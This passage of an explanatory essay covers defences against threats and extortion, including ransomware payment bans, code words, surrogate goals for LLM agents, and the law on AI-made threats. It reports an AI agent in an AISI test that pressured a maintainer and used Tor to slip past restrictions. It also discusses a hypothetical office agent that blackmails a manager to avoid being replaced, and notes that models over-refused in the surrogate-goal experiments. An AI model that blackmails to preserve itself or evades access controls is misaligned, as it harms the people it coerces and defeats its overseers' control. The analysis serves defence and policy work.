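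These limits also make the agent less useful, and a colleague who must approve hundreds of routine letters a day will soon stop reading them. The agent that pressured an open-source maintainer during the UK AI Security Institute's test had open internet access. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July 2026, up to three days after it began, when an alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI now wants its researchers to justify giving an agent internet access. It is also building controls on what agents can reach and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

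Partial limits may not be enough. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and it left behind accounts and files that other agents working on the same exercise found and used. A firm that stops one agent from writing to the directors also has to consider whether that agent could get another to do it.

Targets can also destroy the leverage by revealing the secret themselves. In 2009 a television producer demanded $2 million from the American talk-show host David Letterman to keep quiet about Letterman's affairs with staff members. Letterman went to the authorities and then told his audience about the affairs. The producer went to jail, and Letterman kept his show.

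Confessing costs the manager a lot if it brings the full punishment. But if the firm were more lenient with people who confess, so that confessing cost her only $20,000, she would lose less by confessing than by complying, which had an expected cost of $25,000 in the earlier example. The firm can therefore weaken a blackmailer's leverage without changing the software.

### Checking the claim

A threat that relies on a lie often fails when someone checks it through a second channel. The fake kidnapping of Jennifer DeStefano's daughter failed this way. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word that a relative in trouble could use to prove their identity.

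A failed code word doesn't prove that a kidnapping call is fake. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5% chance that the call is real, and the caller can't give the word. A scammer would fail perhaps 99% of the time, but a real captive might also fail, say 30% of the time, because she panicked or the kidnapper wouldn't let her speak. The parent's estimate should fall to about 1.6%, which may still be too high for the parent to hang up. Reaching the child by phone lowers it to zero, so a failed code word is most useful as a reason to make that call before paying.

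Businesses can use the same method. Bloomberg reported that in July 2024 a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive asked another executive at the company for help with a secret deal. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This was an attempted fraud rather than a threat, but a similar question would protect a technician who received an urgent order in the insurance manager's name. If he calls her back, he should use a number he already has, since an impostor would supply a false one. These cases are only anecdotes, and people whose checks failed may never have learned that they were deceived.

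Checking is less helpful when the leverage is real, because the manager already knows that the agent has her expense claims. She can still find out whether the agent can send them by asking a technician which messages it can send without approval. The question sounds routine, so she wouldn't have to mention her expenses.

### Refusing as a policy

A target who refuses a threat may suffer for it, while the people who benefit are others whom the threatener then leaves alone. Governments have faced this problem for decades when terrorists take hostages, and researchers disagree about how well refusal works.

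*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) studies three groups of countries that made concessions at different rates. It estimates that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted at least 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Britain, which refuses to make concessions, had 137 hostages, while France, which is of similar size and has often paid, had 143. Ransom policy does seem to have made a large difference to whether hostages were freed. Jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain,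 but only 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans.

The two findings are compatible if kidnappers learn that taking Westerners pays but seize whoever is within reach. In that case, a country that refuses to pay helps make kidnapping less profitable everywhere, while its own citizens suffer most of the harm. But the hostage counts don't account for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places, and New America accepts that Americans probably also fared worse because of their country's prominence in world affairs.

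Changing to a policy of refusal can be especially dangerous. France resolved in 2010 to pay ransoms less often and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after the first of these rescues. Kidnappers had no reason yet to believe the new policy, and France undermined it by continuing to pay in some cases.

Philosophers dispute whether it is rational to refuse once a threat has been made. That dispute matters here too, because a government that announces a policy of refusal won't be held captive itself. Refusing can therefore be easier for the government than for the hostages' families, and kidnappers may believe the policy for that reason.

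### Bans on ransom payments

A legal ban on paying ransoms works as a commitment in Schelling's sense. The head of a hospital can truthfully tell a ransomware gang that the law forbids her to pay. The ban raises *c*, her cost of complying, and if enough organisations obey it, attacking them should stop being worthwhile.

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced plans for such a ban, which would stop public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that it should extend to extortion over stolen data, even when the victim's computers still work, and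 that organisations that pay could face fines or other sanctions. Other businesses could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours.

These measures are not law yet. The government intends to put them into its National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would enforce the ban. In the public consultation, 72% of respondents backed the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*.

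There is little evidence that bans on ransom payments in the United States deter attacks. Since late 2021 North Carolina has forbidden its state agencies, local governments and public schools to pay ransomware gangs or communicate with them. GovTech's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports that ransomware hit ten public bodies there in the first half of 2022, and that none paid. The number of publicly known attacks was higher than in 2021 but lower than the 17 recorded in 2020. Attacks were also rising across the country, so we can't tell from these figures how many North Carolina would have suffered without the ban.

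The co-chairs of the Ransomware Task Force, a group of security specialists and former officials, found no clear fall in attacks where governments had barred themselves from paying (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, 2024). Brett Callow, an analyst at the security firm Emsisoft, gave one possible reason in The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). If gangs stopped attacking states with bans, other states would adopt bans too, so gangs have an interest in making bans look useless.

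The British ban may also be too small to change the gangs' behaviour. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop at the defence think tank RUSI where some participants said British victims are probably a single-digit percentage of the world total. If they made up 6% and the ban covered a third of them, it would affect only 2% of a gang's potential victims. Participants also thought most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain.

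The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) considers whether a ban on ransom payments would push gangs towards businesses outside the ban, and rates the risk as low because attacks are opportunistic. But if gangs are so unselective about their victims, the ban won't deter many attacks on hospitals either. AI might make attackers more selective, since an agent that researches each victim could check whether the law allows the victim to pay. That would strengthen both the ban's deterrent effect and the incentive to attack somebody else.

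The most serious objection to banning ransom payments is that some victims can't recover without paying. A ransomware attack in 2024 on Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for London hospitals, led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Daniel and colleagues expected a ban to make such harm worse under the conditions of 2024, because most organisations were badly prepared. They also warned that criminals might test a government's resolve by attacking essential services. Exceptions for emergencies would show criminals which victims to target, but without them victims could resort to paying in secret.

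Secret payments would also give criminals new leverage. Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the security company Recorded Future, described to The Record how a school might hide an illegal ransom in the monthly fee it pays a company to help it recover. The gang would have the chat logs and the transaction record, and could threaten to reveal the payment unless the school paid again. The Home Office thinks most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to handle banned payments, but a desperate victim could look for a less reputable one.

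On this evidence, a ban is easier to defend as a way to keep public money from criminals than as a way to prevent attacks. It could also protect officials from having to decide under pressure, if the government helps them restore their systems. Britain has promised £90 million for cyber security, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban won't cover.

### Telling someone

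A victim who can share the decision doesn't have to rely on what the threatener tells her. North Carolina's ban on ransom payments comes with a duty to report attacks and a state task force that can send people to help. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, told The Record that ruling out payment lets the task force get on with the recovery. Because the ban and the help arrived together, we can't tell from the state's experience which mattered more.

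A company could do something similar for employees whom an AI agent threatens. It could name a person outside their department who would take reports of threats in confidence, and require two people to agree before anyone cancels an agent's replacement or gives it more access. The agent would then have to frighten both. Milgram's volunteers were much more likely to stop when they saw others refuse, which suggests that a second person would help even without the power to overrule the first. A second person would help less if the agent had a secret about each of them.

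Victims of sexual extortion can use services that limit the spread of an image. Take It Down, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs, covers images of people under 18, and the British charity behind StopNCII.org offers a similar service to adults. The victim's own device turns the picture into a digital fingerprint called a hash, so the picture never leaves the device. Participating websites compare the hash with uploads and can remove matches.

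This lowers *H*, because fewer people will see the image if the extortionist carries out the threat. It also gives the victim something to do other than pay. But the hash doesn't block the image on sites that don't take part or in encrypted messages. It is also weaker against fabricated images, because the extortionist can make a new picture with a different hash.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025, which shares the service's name, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, or to threaten to do so in order to extort or intimidate them. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim may still fear those 48 hours more than anything later, since classmates can save a picture in seconds.

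### Giving threats a harmless target

When an AI agent negotiates for its owner, the owner can try to make threats against it harmless by giving it a surrogate goal, an idea the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. This extra goal is to prevent something that wouldn't harm the owner, and the agent cares about it as much as about preventing the real harm. A threatener can then threaten the harmless thing instead.

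Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has told his agent that if Alice burns $100, it should treat this as if she had spent the money on hostile advertising. Leaving the market would cost Bob $1,000, and the advertisements would cost him $5,000. The agent gives in to 40% of threats, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses.

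If Alice threatens to advertise, Bob's expected loss is 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.6 × $5,000, or $3,400. If she threatens to burn money, his expected loss is only $400, because he loses money only when his agent gives in. Alice does equally well either way because the agent is just as likely to yield and carrying out either threat costs her $100. Bob could also make his agent slightly less likely to yield to threats of advertising, which would give Alice a reason to threaten to burn money instead.

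A surrogate goal doesn't leave the threatener worse off, as a policy of refusal does, so she has less reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to work out how likely a threat is. But he still pays whenever the agent gives in, so the surrogate goal protects him from carried-out threats but not from extortion.

In April 2026, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. The researchers used 101 scenarios, mostly written by GPT-4 and then corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

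The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. A surrogate goal worked if a model gave in to the threat of burning money as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. In early trials, some models never gave in, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions about which threats deserved a response.

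The researchers then tried several methods. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the model's instructions. Another was to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on examples of the desired responses. A third used three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated it into the equivalent ordinary threat in the second conversation and responded to the translation in the third. A variant of this method used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

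The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context reveals that the threat is harmless. In the last conversation, the model receives only an ordinary threat.

The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which someone's money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model that cared too much about burning money might spend its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation. The table shows how well the methods worked.

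| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, with written reasoning | Poor | Just over 5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |
| Three separate conversations | Almost as good | 1 to 5 points |

The three-conversation method was the best overall because it changed the model's other behaviour least. Simple instructions also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. But the three-conversation method needs a model that will do the translation, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

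These were old models by 2026, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. More importantly, nobody played Alice in the experiment, so it shows that a model can respond to harmless threats as if they were harmful, but not that anyone would make the harmless threats instead. Alice would first have to believe that the agent cares about burnt money, and she has good reason to doubt it, since Bob obviously doesn't. If she ignores the surrogate goal, Bob is no better protected than before.

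Surrogate goals could also attract more threats. Threatening to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant may be a crime, whereas threatening to burn one's own money usually isn't, so a threatener who switches to the second threat runs less risk of punishment. If the harmless threat is easier to make or carry out than the original, people may make more threats, and an agent with a surrogate goal will sometimes give in to them.

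Real disputes also involve more than a choice between yielding and refusing. Bob's agent might respond to hostile advertisements by running favourable ones, but it has no obvious equivalent response when Alice burns money. A threat may affect someone else whom the surrogate version would leave out. A surrogate goal also doesn't directly help the insurance manager, because she can't decide to care about a stranger's banknotes as much as her own reputation.

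### Who answers for an agent's threat?

Extortion laws were written for threats made by people. In England and Wales, blackmail requires an intent to gain money or property or to make someone else lose it, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. American federal law makes it a crime to send a threat across state lines to harm someone's reputation, with intent to extort money or anything else of value. A criminal who tells an AI agent to make such a threat is as guilty as one who makes it himself.

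Nobody told the office agent to make its threat. Software can't be prosecuted, and nobody at the insurance firm intended to blackmail the manager, so probably nobody has committed the offence. That could change if the directors learned about the threats and let the agent continue because they liked the results. The demand also fits English blackmail law poorly, because the agent demanded to be kept running, which isn't money or property, although its supplier would go on collecting a fee.

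The manager would have a better chance if she sued for damages. To prove negligence, she would have to show that the firm or the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Anthropic's published blackmail tests make it harder for either to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The firm could reply that she wouldn't have had a problem if she hadn't padded her expenses.

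A company can't expect to escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information its chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

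New European rules on defective products explicitly include software and are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover medically recognised psychological harm, which a severe threat might cause, but not lost pay or a damaged reputation alone. A victim also has to find someone to sue, and the operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun came forward only anonymously and could have stayed silent.

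### Breaking the law under threat

Suppose the agent makes the firm's technician delete evidence of its messages by threatening to reveal his affair. If deleting the evidence is a crime, he may want to plead duress, which excuses some people who break the law because of a threat. In England, the threat must generally be of death or serious injury, and he must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. In the United States, the influential Model Penal Code requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist. A threat to reveal an affair would not normally be enough under either rule.

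A parent who stole money to pay a fake kidnapper would have a stronger case. English courts ask what she reasonably believed, so her defence wouldn't fail just because a computer had produced her daughter's voice. She would still have to explain why she didn't call the police.

These rules resemble Wertheimer's requirement that a coerced person have no reasonable choice but to give in, though criminal law sets a much higher standard. If any threat excused a crime, a blackmailer could give his victims immunity for the crimes he ordered them to commit. Contract law is more lenient, and a court may release someone from a contract she made under illegitimate pressure. If the agent had blackmailed the manager into signing a long contract with its supplier, she or the firm might be able to cancel it.

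### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the ban in force.

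It isn't clear that the ban covers a plain threat. The Act addresses techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they otherwise would not have made. But the manager might understand her position perfectly and give in because both her options are bad. A bluff or a false deadline would fit the wording better, because it misleads her. The Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, which could matter if a chatbot threatened a child.

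Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, which extortionists can use as fabricated leverage. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider whose product has another purpose still breaks this rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and the product lacks adequate safeguards. The ban should make the images harder to produce with ordinary commercial tools, but an extortionist can keep using software he has already downloaded.

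### What developers' rules cover

Some AI developers treat manipulation as a serious risk in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, to cover models that someone could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through other rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons and automating AI research, but not for manipulation.

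The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. It describes this risk in terms of persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and doesn't address threats separately.

Developers mostly address threats separately from manipulation. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to use its products to threaten or intimidate people, and Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail. An agent that threatens someone to avoid being replaced also raises the question of whether people can control it, and several frameworks treat control and manipulation as separate risks. A developer that tests only how well its model persuades people could therefore miss a model that argues badly but would threaten to reveal someone's secret.
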